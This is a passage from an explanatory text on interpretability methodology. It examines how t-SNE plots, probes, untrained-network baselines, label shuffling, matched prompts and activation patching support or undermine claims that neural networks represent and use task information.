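The new point had this effect because, in high dimensions, the average is much closer to every point than the points are to each other. If the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension and their centres are 20 apart, two points from the same group are about 63 apart and two points from different groups about 66, but the overall average is only about 46 from each of them. The average becomes every point's nearest neighbour, which Bergam and colleagues call a hub, and this reduces the affinities between points in the same cluster. The effect persisted in samples of 1,000 and 5,000 points.

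They placed that point deliberately, but a researcher could add a similar one by accident, for example by including the average activation in the dataset before running t-SNE to mark the centre of the data. An unusually generic prompt might act as a weaker hub. Counting how often each activation appears among the nearest neighbours of the others would reveal such a hub.

Bergam and colleagues also tested embeddings from a language model, which are closer to the activations in task plots. They used RoBERTa to turn 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. They then added 220 artificial points, each made by averaging ten random articles with one of two central points in the data, to link articles on different topics. This halved the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. A plot of real language data can therefore lose much of its structure when about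 10% more points are added, although ordinary articles would rarely lie in positions that cause this.

### Outliers drawn too close

In the same test, Bergam and colleagues added 1,100 points that lay far from the articles. The topic clusters remained, and t-SNE absorbed the outliers into the overall layout. This makes the plot robust, but readers may not notice that a third of the points are outliers.

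Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how far t-SNE can place a single outlier from the other points. Their measure is the width of the empty gap between the outlier and the other points, divided by the largest distance among those other points (or by 1, if that distance is smaller than 1). In a finished t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27. The original data has no such limit, so an activation a thousand times farther out than the rest would appear at most about three times the width of the other points away. In the paper's plots, the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2.

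t-SNE limits how far an isolated activation can sit from its neighbours in the plot. Even an isolated activation has a substantial affinity to its nearest points in the original space, but its affinity to them in the plot falls towards zero as it moves away. Beyond a certain distance, attraction to its neighbours exceeds repulsion and pulls it back.

Bergam and colleagues illustrate the problem with 5,050 records from a dataset of financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. The PCA plot separated most of the fraudulent records from the rest, but the t-SNE plot mixed them in with the legitimate ones.

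Outliers can also affect the rest of the plot. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) tested how t-SNE plots respond to small changes in the data and found signs that the apparent clusters in one dataset depended on outliers.

### How researchers use the plots

Jeon and colleagues checked whether researchers choose projections that suit their questions. They reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to study data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, more than twice as many as any other method. Across all methods, 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of projection, and almost none reported settings such as perplexity.

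The review divides the uses of these plots into seven tasks. It rates t-SNE as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances, densities or how far apart known classes are. Researchers often used it for the unsuitable tasks. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers often judge class separation to explain how a trained model distinguishes between classes. For this task, the review recommends PCA or multidimensional scaling, since t-SNE can show whether classes mix but tends to exaggerate the distance between them.

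Published warnings seem to have had little effect. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* appeared in 2016, and the pattern remained when Jeon and colleagues left out papers from before that year. They also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods, and several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

These figures are only a rough guide to the interpretability literature, because the review covers visualisation journals and conferences. It also assesses each method as a whole, regardless of settings, so a t-SNE plot with a perplexity of 3 counts the same as one with a perplexity of 50.

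The review's favourable rating for outliers is hard to reconcile with the fraud example. Jeon and colleagues based the rating partly on an earlier user study in which t-SNE and UMAP helped people identify outliers better than PCA did. The theorem limits only how far away an outlier can appear, so it does not directly contradict that study. A point just outside a cluster may still be easy to spot. But the fraudulent records did not stand out at all, so measuring each activation's distance to its nearest neighbours in the original space is a safer way to find unusual activations than relying on the plot.

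### The dispute in single-cell biology

Much of the debate about these plots has been in biology. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, then use t-SNE or UMAP to plot the cells and look for cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argued that the distortions make such plots "counter-productive" even for exploration.

One test compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot with its 30 nearest in the original data. On average, fewer than about 14 were the same. Another test used two groups of mouse embryo cells that had grown under different conditions. Depending on how the data was prepared, the UMAP plot either made groups that were well mixed in the original space look more separate, or made groups that were separate there look mixed. The same kind of error in a task plot would reverse the conclusion about whether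 the tasks are separate.

In "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics", Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. They then measured how well the plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores but argued that they measure the wrong thing. Both scores depend on distances, which t-SNE does not try to preserve. They added tests of whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type, and whether they were the same cells as in the original data:

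| Plot | Neighbours of the same type | Original neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE and UMAP | Over 90% | 15% to 40% |
| PCA and the elephant | Under 62% | Under 5% |

t-SNE and UMAP lost most of the exact neighbours but usually replaced them with cells of the same type. This answers the elephant argument well, because an arbitrary shape would not keep cell types together. It doesn't remove the other distortions that Chari and Pachter found, and the two sides disagree on one point of fact. Chari and Pachter could predict a cell's type less accurately from its neighbours in the plot than from its neighbours in higher dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found the plot as good or better. They used different numbers of neighbours and partly different datasets, which may explain the disagreement.

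The original studies had identified many of the cell types by clustering the same gene measurements, so some agreement between the types and the plots was already likely. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated their tests on simulated cells whose types they knew, and t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant-shaped plot did not.

Lause and colleagues also found that silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. They take this to suggest that the original distances are a poor guide, because noise in thousands of genes makes all cells look about equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues would call it exaggeration. Both readings are consistent with the mathematics. A biologist who wants to know which types of cell are present may reasonably prefer the plot. But a claim that a network keeps its tasks far apart is about the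 original distances, so it needs the score from the original data.

Both sides accept that the plots distort distances. Lause and colleagues advise against using them for quantitative analysis, and say that researchers should check anything they notice in a plot against the original data. That check is easier for tasks than for cell types, because the researcher wrote or chose the prompts and knows which task each belongs to before recording any activations. The researcher can then compute neighbour purity and the silhouette score on the full vectors with a few lines of code.

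## Controls for input differences, chance and architecture

Addition prompts contain digits, film reviews tend to be long, and factual questions end in a question mark. Almost any calculation on the text, even by a network with random weights, would give different results for these three kinds of prompt. The groups in the activations can therefore be real without reflecting anything the network has learned about the tasks. Separate controls can test whether input differences or the network's architecture explain the groups.

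| Possible explanation | Control | What passing it supports |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE exaggerated the separation | Measure the full activations | Separability and, with a probe, encoding |
| The match with the tasks is luck | Shuffle the task labels | The same two claims, beyond chance |
| The inputs already differ, and any network would pass this on | Repeat on the raw text, the embedding layer and untrained copies | Encoding that training has added |
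| The groups follow length, dataset or another variable | Recolour and rescore by that variable | Separability by task in particular |
| Each task has its own wording | Match the inputs across tasks | Encoding of the task, not just its wording |

None of these controls supports the use claim or the specialisation claim, because the researcher never changes an activation or disables part of the network to see what happens to the output.

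### Three scores for the full activations

For $n$ points with $k$ nearest neighbours each, the average neighbour purity is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]$$

where $N_k(i)$ is the set of point $i$'s nearest neighbours, $c_i$ is its task, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Purity, the silhouette score and a linear probe's accuracy can disagree. Suppose the mean activations for two tasks differ by 4 in one of 768 coordinates, and every coordinate varies independently within each task with a standard deviation of 1. A probe trained on enough prompts to find that coordinate would be right about 98% of the time. But the squared distance between two activations would average 1,536 within a task and 1,552 between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 78, so purity would be only modestly above chance and the silhouette score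 would be close to 0. These results would support the encoding claim but not the separability claim.

The probe needs a separate test set because, with 150 prompts and 768 coordinates, it can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

### Shuffling the labels

With three tasks of 50 prompts each, every prompt has 149 possible neighbours, 49 of which share its task, so chance purity is 49/149, or about 0.33. Chance purity can be much higher if the groups are unequal. With 200 sentiment prompts and 10 addition prompts, it is 0.91 overall but only 0.04 for the addition prompts, so researchers should report purity for each task separately.

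To see how much purity varies by luck, the researcher leaves the activations alone, reassigns the task labels at random and calculates purity again. If $m$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+m}{B+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffled scores is as high as the real one, $p$ is 0.001. For 150 prompts with ten neighbours each, most shuffled scores would fall between about 0.30 and 0.36. A real purity of 0.40 would pass easily, but a small difference in prompt length between the tasks could produce that score, so passing the test rules out only chance.

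Shuffling can also mislead if the prompts come from templates. Suppose each of three tasks has five templates with ten prompts each, and every prompt's nine nearest neighbours come from its own template. Purity is then 1, far above any shuffled score. But it would still be 1 if the researcher had divided the 15 templates among the tasks at random. Counting only neighbours from other templates avoids this problem.

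Testing more layers increases the chance of a false positive. If 12 layers were independent and none had any real structure, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass a test at the 5% level. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) used 10,000 shuffles per layer to test whether instructions with similar meanings had similar activations, and corrected the results for the number of layers. The study also used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random groupings, to measure how well clusters matched task categories. The researchers preferred ARI to the silhouette score because compact clusters may reflect something other than the tasks.

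### What the inputs and a random network already separate

For the baseline that takes the least compute, the researcher represents each prompt by its word counts instead of network activations and calculates the same scores. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple word-count classifiers separated two kinds of prompt almost as well as probes did. The activations for these prompts had looked clearly separate in earlier projections.

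The next baseline is the embedding layer, which contains the vectors for individual tokens before the network combines them. This baseline works well for activations averaged over a prompt, but it is a weak control for last-token activations because the last token's embedding contains nothing about the words before it. If every prompt ends in the same token, last-token embeddings cannot distinguish the tasks, however different the rest of the text is.

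An untrained copy has the same architecture but random weights, so it does combine the tokens. Random weights preserve more structure than one might expect. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\mathbf{x}-W\mathbf{y}\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2$$

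With 768 rows, the squared distance typically changes by only about 5%, so groups that were separate before the layer stay separate after it. A transformer layer does more than this, but it also adds its output to its input vector, which helps preserve the input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper argues that methods for studying neural networks can produce similar false findings, and recommends testing the methods on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

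In one experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict sentiment. They repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies, although the trained model's advantage grew in later layers. Averaging probably helped the random copies, since a word like "terrible" affects the average whatever the weights are. When the probes predicted each word's part of speech instead, the trained model beat the random copies only in the middle layers.

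The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and is preserved by layers with random weights, so the useful figure is how much the trained network adds.

There are several ways to build an untrained copy, and each tests something slightly different. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared three of them on Pythia, a family of language models:

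| Copy | What stays from training | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The token vectors | The architecture passes on what the embeddings contain |
| All weights redrawn at the trained scale | Only the average and spread of each weight matrix | The architecture passes on which tokens appear |
| The model's own starting weights | Nothing | The same, but with weights of a different size |

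Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations into features that people can interpret. In many settings, automated interpretability scores for the features were similar for trained and random models. But a single overall score did not capture how the features differed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one token or a few.

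The copies with redrawn weights also behaved more like the trained model than the starting weights did. A researcher who compares a trained network only with its starting weights may therefore credit training with effects of weight size.

An invented example shows how these baselines change the reading of a plot. Imagine three tasks with 50 prompts each, last-layer activations averaged over tokens, and ten neighbours per prompt:

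| Invented measurement | Neighbour purity |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.33 |
| Word counts | 0.81 |
| Embedding layer | 0.84 |
| Last layer, average of 20 untrained copies | 0.88 |
| Last layer, trained network | 0.92 |

The trained network scores 0.59 above chance, and the untrained copies score 0.55 above it. Both would probably produce clean clusters in a t-SNE plot. If none of the 20 untrained copies reached 0.92, $p$ would be 1/21, or about 0.048. Training may therefore have added something, but only about 0.04 to the score. The separability and encoding claims would still be true of the trained network, but the plot would be poor evidence that the network *learned* to separate the tasks. It also would not settle the use claim, because a trained network can rely on differences that were already present in its input.

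These prompts are also too easy to show much about training, because an untrained network already scores 0.88 and training can add at most 0.12. Harder prompts that use similar words in every task would lower the baseline.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) shows t-SNE plots of a network's features for cat and car photographs before and after training. The trained features form two clumps, and the untrained ones look completely mixed. Yet a point's nearest neighbour in the plot belonged to the same class about 62% of the time before training and 78% after. If the two classes were equally common, chance would be about 50%, so the untrained network had some structure that was not visible by eye. The same measurement on the original features could give different figures.

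### Control tasks for probes

A probe can score well by recognising individual inputs instead of the property that interests the researcher. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

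| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could memorise nearly any labels. Measuring selectivity as well as accuracy can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The probe may have scored well on the first layer partly because that layer made individual words easier to identify.

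For task plots, the equivalent control task gives each template a random task label and tests the probe on new prompts from the same templates. Giving each prompt its own random label would not work, because no probe could predict the labels of new prompts. If the probe predicts the random template labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be recognising templates. To check, the researcher can train it on the real labels for some templates and test it on others.

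A probe could be highly selective without detecting the task itself. For example, a probe that detects digits could identify addition prompts from any template and fail completely on random template labels. Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in 2026, but they go a little too far for tasks when they take a high value to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

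Other researchers have criticised how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in a control task. The control therefore rewards pure memorisation and hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that two controls disagreed about its probe. The probe reached 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those tested, but a comparison with random models suggested the opposite. The two controls measure different things, because a control task changes the labels and keeps the trained network, while the comparison with random models keeps the labels and replaces the trained network with an untrained one.

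### Recolouring the same plot

A researcher can colour the same t-SNE plot by variables other than the task. For text prompts, useful variables include length, final token, template, source dataset and the first token of the correct answer. If one of these matches the clusters better than the task does, that variable may explain the clusters.

Muth, Marinov and Reiß (2026), in *Probing Intrinsic Medical Task Relationships*, studied 30 image tasks, such as outlining an organ, removing noise or rotating a scan, across 39 medical datasets. Each point in their plots represented one example of a task, made up of an input image and the correct output image. As a baseline for their own method, they ran the two images separately through CLIP, a general model trained to match pictures with captions, and joined the resulting vectors. The t-SNE plot of these vectors showed some consistent clusters when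 coloured by task, but colouring it by dataset showed that CLIP had mostly grouped examples from the same dataset. Another plot contained many small clusters, each with a single image under several tasks.

The way the points were built probably explains many of these small clusters. Outlining an organ and drawing a box around it use the same input image, so half of the combined vector is identical for both tasks.

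CLIP's grouping looks more one-sided in the plot than in measurements from the original space. Muth and colleagues also predicted each example's task and dataset from its nearest neighbours in that space. Across all tasks and datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that reaches 100% for perfect predictions) was 82.6% for the task and 81.8% for the dataset. The vectors contained about equally good information about both, which colouring the plot by task or by dataset would not have revealed. Researchers should therefore calculate purity for every variable they colour by.

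CLIP is also a clear example of a network that encodes which task an image comes from without using that information to perform the task. It performed none of the 30 tasks and only processed pictures of their inputs and outputs. These pictures can differ visibly between tasks. For example, an outline of an organ looks nothing like a rotated scan.

To check whether activations cluster by task and not only by dataset, a researcher can count only neighbours from other datasets. If purity is still well above chance, shared datasets cannot explain it. The researcher needs to recalculate the chance level, because excluding neighbours from the same dataset changes how many candidates each task has.

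### Matching the inputs

Recolouring a plot cannot separate the effects of two variables that always occur together. In the study of truthfulness by Azizian and colleagues, each task had its own dataset, so colouring by task or by dataset would give the same picture. The researcher has to create prompts in which one variable changes without the other.

Researchers can control for input differences by using the same text for different tasks. A prompt could begin with "Add the numbers" or "Judge the sentiment", continue with the same film review containing two numbers, and end with "Answer:". The last token and nearly all the words are identical across tasks. The activations could still differ because of the words in the instruction, so each task also needs several instructions with different vocabulary. If prompts group by task across those wordings, neither the review nor any single instruction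 can explain the grouping.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, shows how much this can matter. Earlier studies had trained linear probes to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from an ordinary user, and took their success as evidence that models recognise tests. But test questions usually have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova made the two kinds of prompt similar in length, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the usual way, and then tried it on prompts that combined purpose and format differently:

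| Prompts | Usual training: classified as a test | Mixed-format training: classified as a test |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in test format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests rewritten in test format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned the format. A second probe, trained on all four kinds of prompt, classified nearly all the prompts correctly. That is weaker evidence that the model represents a prompt's purpose, because the conversational test prompts all came from one dataset of dialogues, which the probe could have learned to recognise.

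Wording can also change comparisons between models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a prompt as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and placed identical task text inside each. The difference between the average activations under a test wording and an ordinary-use wording gives a direction that should represent "being tested". Directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

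Noël then scored how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four sizes of Qwen2.5. Changing only the wording of the ordinary prompts moved the correlation between score and model size from 0.94 to -0.82. Raja and Vats's ranking of three GPT-2 models could depend on their prompts in the same way, so a claim about model size needs to be tested with several wordings for each task.

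However, two wordings of the same task may call for different processing. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that explained a task with prompts that gave examples of it. The two kinds of prompt produced different task representations and relied on partly overlapping parts of the model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines the overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) produced output related to "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital, whether the prompt used examples or instructions. For a task about products and their makers, its output related to "companies". Two wordings of a task can therefore form separate clusters even though the model processes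 them partly in the same way.

When researchers cannot rewrite the inputs, they have to match them afterwards. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) studies how reasoning models represent visual grid puzzles and measures how often two puzzles that require the same action have closer activations than two that require different actions. It then repeats the comparison among puzzles with similar-looking grids, using six matching rules. Before comparing activations, the researchers subtract the average activation at each layer to remove any constant offset that can distort cosine similarity.

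### Fifty synthetic tasks

Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, used several of these controls in one experiment. They trained a six-layer model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on 50 invented tasks. Each task was a list of five pairs of symbols, and each example contained an instruction, an input symbol and the output symbol the model had to predict.

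The instructions were strings of symbols. Each task had one to six patterns for generating them, and each pattern supplied ten instructions, so instructions for the same task could look very different. Wu and Varshney report an average of 152 instruction variants per task. They probably counted each combination of an instruction and an input, because their settings allow at most 60 separate instructions per task, and the 7,615 training and validation examples average 152 per task.

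The tasks also shared inputs. The 250 pairs used only 25 symbols, so each symbol was the input in about ten tasks on average. Wu and Varshney recorded the activation at the input symbol, the last token before the answer, so the same final token appeared in many tasks. The model had to use the instruction to produce the correct output.

A harder test changed one word in some of the training instructions and assigned the altered instructions to a new task with the same inputs but different outputs. A model that grouped examples only by how similar their instructions looked would put these examples with the originals.

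Wu and Varshney looked for clusters with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around central points. They set the number of groups to the true number of tasks and compared the resulting groups with the task labels. Agreement rose strongly during training, was generally higher in later layers, and also appeared for instructions the model had not seen. It hardly changed in layer 0, which contains only the embedding of the input symbol.

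The layer-0 baseline confirms that the input symbol alone does not reveal the task. It cannot show how much an untrained network would separate the tasks by mixing in the instructions, because no information from the instructions has reached the input symbol at layer 0. The rise in separation during training is better evidence here, because it is measured in the same layers earlier and later in training.

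Their use of t-SNE makes the k-means scores weaker evidence. Before clustering, they sometimes used t-SNE, at a perplexity of 10, to reduce the activations to three dimensions "if it benefits the subsequent clustering performance". They measured that performance against the task labels, so the labels helped decide which version to report. Taking the better of two scores can only raise the result, and t-SNE can turn long or uneven groups into compact ones that suit k-means. A high score shows that this procedure can recover the tasks, but not that the tasks are far apart in the original space.

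Wu and Varshney's neighbour count avoids this problem. For each unseen example, they found the ten nearest training examples, using the original activations rather than t-SNE, and calculated the share from the same task. This share, called neighbour purity, rose dramatically during training, so t-SNE cannot have created the grouping.

The neighbour count doesn't test whether the model groups a task's different patterns together. The unseen instructions came from the same patterns as the training instructions, so an example could score perfectly if all ten neighbours shared its pattern, even if the model kept the task's other patterns far away. The k-means scores do test this grouping, but they may depend on t-SNE. Counting only neighbours from other patterns, for tasks that have more than one, would test it without t-SNE.

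Wu and Varshney's 2024 preprint reports an F1 score above 0.9 on a sample that included both the hard examples and their originals. This is good evidence that the activations were not grouped by the appearance of the instruction alone. However, the model had trained on these examples. Each hard example also had a different correct output from its original, so late layers may have separated them partly because the model was preparing to predict different symbols. The output cannot explain the task clusters in general, since a single task can have up to five different outputs.

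The experiment supports the encoding claim well for this small model, and it supports separability in the sense that neighbours tend to share a task. Wu and Varshney also found that clustering and task accuracy tended to rise together during training, with correlations above 0.6 in later layers. This is consistent with the model using the clusters, but training could also increase both without the model using them.

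They then tested five larger language models on 16 tasks in ordinary language, with about 50 rewordings of each instruction. The controls were weaker in this test. They grouped the tasks into three categories (translation, grammar and general knowledge) and reported the layer that matched those categories best. The F1 scores ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, but fell to between 0.47 and 0.65 when they used the 16 individual tasks as labels.

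The input words could explain much of the agreement between the clusters and the categories. The knowledge tasks used names of people and places, the grammar tasks used English adjectives, nouns and verbs, and half of the translation tasks used foreign words. In the three LLaMA models, the clusters matched particular combinations of task, input and answer (ARI about 0.9) better than they matched the categories (ARI 0.76 to 0.87). Using the same English nouns for French translation, Spanish translation and pluralization would restore the control that the synthetic experiment had.

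## Testing whether the network uses the task information

Clusters can remain after every control in the previous section and still have no effect on the network's output, because two networks can have identical activations at a layer but use them differently in later layers.

Imagine two small networks that add or subtract one-digit numbers. For each prompt, both hold the same four numbers in their middle layer. The first, $t$, is 100 for addition and -100 for subtraction. The next two are the numbers in the prompt, $a$ and $b$. The last, $c$, is $b$ for addition and $-b$ for subtraction. For 7 - 2, the layer holds $(-100, 7, 2, -2)$. The networks then compute their answers in different ways:

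$$\text{Network 1: } a+\frac{t}{100}\,b \qquad\qquad \text{Network 2: } a+c$$

Both networks output 5. A t-SNE plot of the layer would show two clean clusters, because $t$ differs by 200 between the tasks and the other numbers vary by at most 18. Neighbour purity, the silhouette score and a probe's accuracy would also be the same for both networks. But only Network 1 uses $t$, the number that creates the clusters. In Network 2, $t$ is left over from an earlier step. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to change $t$ and check the output. If $t$ becomes 100, Network 1 outputs 9 and Network 2 still outputs 5.

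### How patching and ablation work

Giving $t$ the value it has in an addition prompt is an example of activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a donor prompt and saves all or part of an activation. They then run the network on a recipient prompt, replace the matching values with the saved ones, and let the later layers finish the calculation.

How much they overwrite matters. If they copy all four numbers from the donor prompt 3 + 4, both networks output 7, the donor's answer. The same would happen in any network whose output depends entirely on this layer. A more informative patch transfers the task without the answer. The output should then combine the donor's task with the recipient's own numbers, as when Network 1 outputs 9 for 7 and 2.

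Ablation removes information instead of swapping it. If the researcher sets $t$ to zero, Network 1 outputs 7, which is neither the sum nor the difference, and Network 2's output does not change. This shows that Network 1 depends on $t$, but a wrong answer is less informative about what $t$ does than a switch from subtraction to addition would be.

To test the specialisation claim, the researcher has to ablate at least two parts of the network and measure at least two tasks. Suppose removing one part harms addition but not sentiment. This may just be because addition is harder and so fails first after any damage. If removing another part harms sentiment but not addition, difficulty can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

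### Task vectors in language models

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may answer "Yellow". *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model compresses the examples into a single activation at the last arrow, called a task vector, and then applies this vector to the query, "Corn".

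To test this, they replaced the real query with a dummy such as "Plum" and saved the activation at the arrow in a middle layer as the task vector. This vector could not contain the answer for "Corn" because that word was not in the prompt. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and overwrote the arrow's activation with the task vector.

They did this for 18 tasks with one-token answers, on seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. They chose the layer for each model using separate data. Without examples or a patch, the models averaged 10% to 20% accuracy. With the patch, they kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. The results for LLaMA 7B show how much the tasks varied:

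| Task | No examples | Patched | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a list | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| French to English | 15% | 66% | 70% |
| Lower case to upper case | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| First letter of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 13% | 76% | 84% |

The result for the first letter of a list is weak evidence, because the model usually gave that letter without being told to. The patch also worked badly in some cases. In Pythia 2.8B, English-to-Spanish translation reached only 26% accuracy with the patch, compared with 76% with examples.

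Hendel and colleagues also made 50 task vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, using different examples and dummy queries for each vector. In a t-SNE plot, each task formed its own cluster. They also compared distances between the vectors and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. They present these distances as histograms without a summary score, but the comparison supports the separability claim better than the plot does.

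The clusters alone could reflect vocabulary, since French words appear in the French-to-English prompts and country names in the prompts about capitals. A further experiment makes that explanation much less likely. The researchers paired tasks that take the same kind of input but require different outputs, gave the model examples of one task, and patched in the vector for the other:

| Examples in the prompt | Patched task vector | Follows the examples without the patch | Follows the vector with the patch |
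|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last letter of a list | First letter of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

Without the patch, the model followed the examples at least 92% of the time, so it can rarely have given the other task's answer. With the patch, it usually gave that answer even though the examples contradicted it. This is strong evidence that the model uses the task information, at least for these simple tasks.

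Hendel and colleagues also tried to interpret the vectors by converting them into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. For the task of naming capitals, the highest-scoring words in LLaMA 13B included "capital" and "cities". In Pythia 12B they were mostly single letters and common words such as "the", yet patching in the vector raised accuracy to 58%, compared with 82% when the prompt included examples. A model can therefore use a vector even when its highest-scoring words don't reveal the task.

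### What a single vector leaves out

Some tasks seem to need more information than one vector can carry. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested tasks that run in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b". With ten examples in the prompt, LLaMA 7B got every answer right. With a patched task vector, it got 55% right, although vectors for the separate directions had reached 91% and 99%. It usually produced the right letter, but often in the wrong case.

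They conjecture that a task vector works like a single example, built from a weighted mixture of the examples in the prompt. In the simplified transformers they analysed, one example can produce only a rank-one mapping, $W=\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$. This turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, $\mathbf{u}$. To swap $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, the mapping must satisfy

$$W\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{y}, \qquad W\mathbf{y}=\mathbf{x}$$

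so both must be multiples of $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{x}=k\mathbf{y}$, then $\mathbf{y}=W\mathbf{x}=kW\mathbf{y}=k\mathbf{x}=k^2\mathbf{y}$, which means that $k$ is 1 or -1. The mapping can swap two vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites. This fits the two exceptions that Dong and colleagues found, copying a letter (98% with the patch) and giving an antonym (73%, compared with 83% with examples). The proof doesn't cover LLaMA, whose attention is more complicated, but the pattern of failures supports the conjecture.

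LLaMA 7B can swap cases perfectly when it has the examples, so it must use information that the single vector lacks. Patching can therefore underestimate what the model uses.

Patching can also overestimate how much the network uses the task information. In the simplified transformers, task vectors formed at the arrows, but prompts with arrows gave no better predictions than prompts without them. The vectors helped only when training randomly removed tokens, because they served as backup copies of the examples. So a patched vector can be enough to perform a task even if the model doesn't need it in an ordinary run. The experiment with conflicting tasks partly reduces this concern, because the model followed the vector even though the examples were available.

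In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, such as working out a linear function from examples. In a three-layer model, patching in a task vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing. In eight-layer models, patching was barely better than guessing, even though the models could learn the tasks from examples. Yang and colleagues suggest that deeper models spread the task information over several layers.

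They then added a training objective that rewarded correct predictions from a patched vector. After this training, patching worked about as well as giving examples, as long as the vector came from a middle or late layer. A failed patch at one location therefore doesn't show that the network ignores the task information, because the information may be spread across several places.

### Swapping one Markov chain for another

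In a small enough model, a researcher can calculate what the output should be after a patch. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own probabilities, and the model had to predict the next state, so each chain counts as a task.

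The model can predict the next state in two main ways. It can count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current one in the sequence, which also works for chains it has never seen. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with about 94 to 7,000 training chains, the model first learns to count and later switches to identifying chains. Good predictions alone therefore don't show that the model has identified the task.

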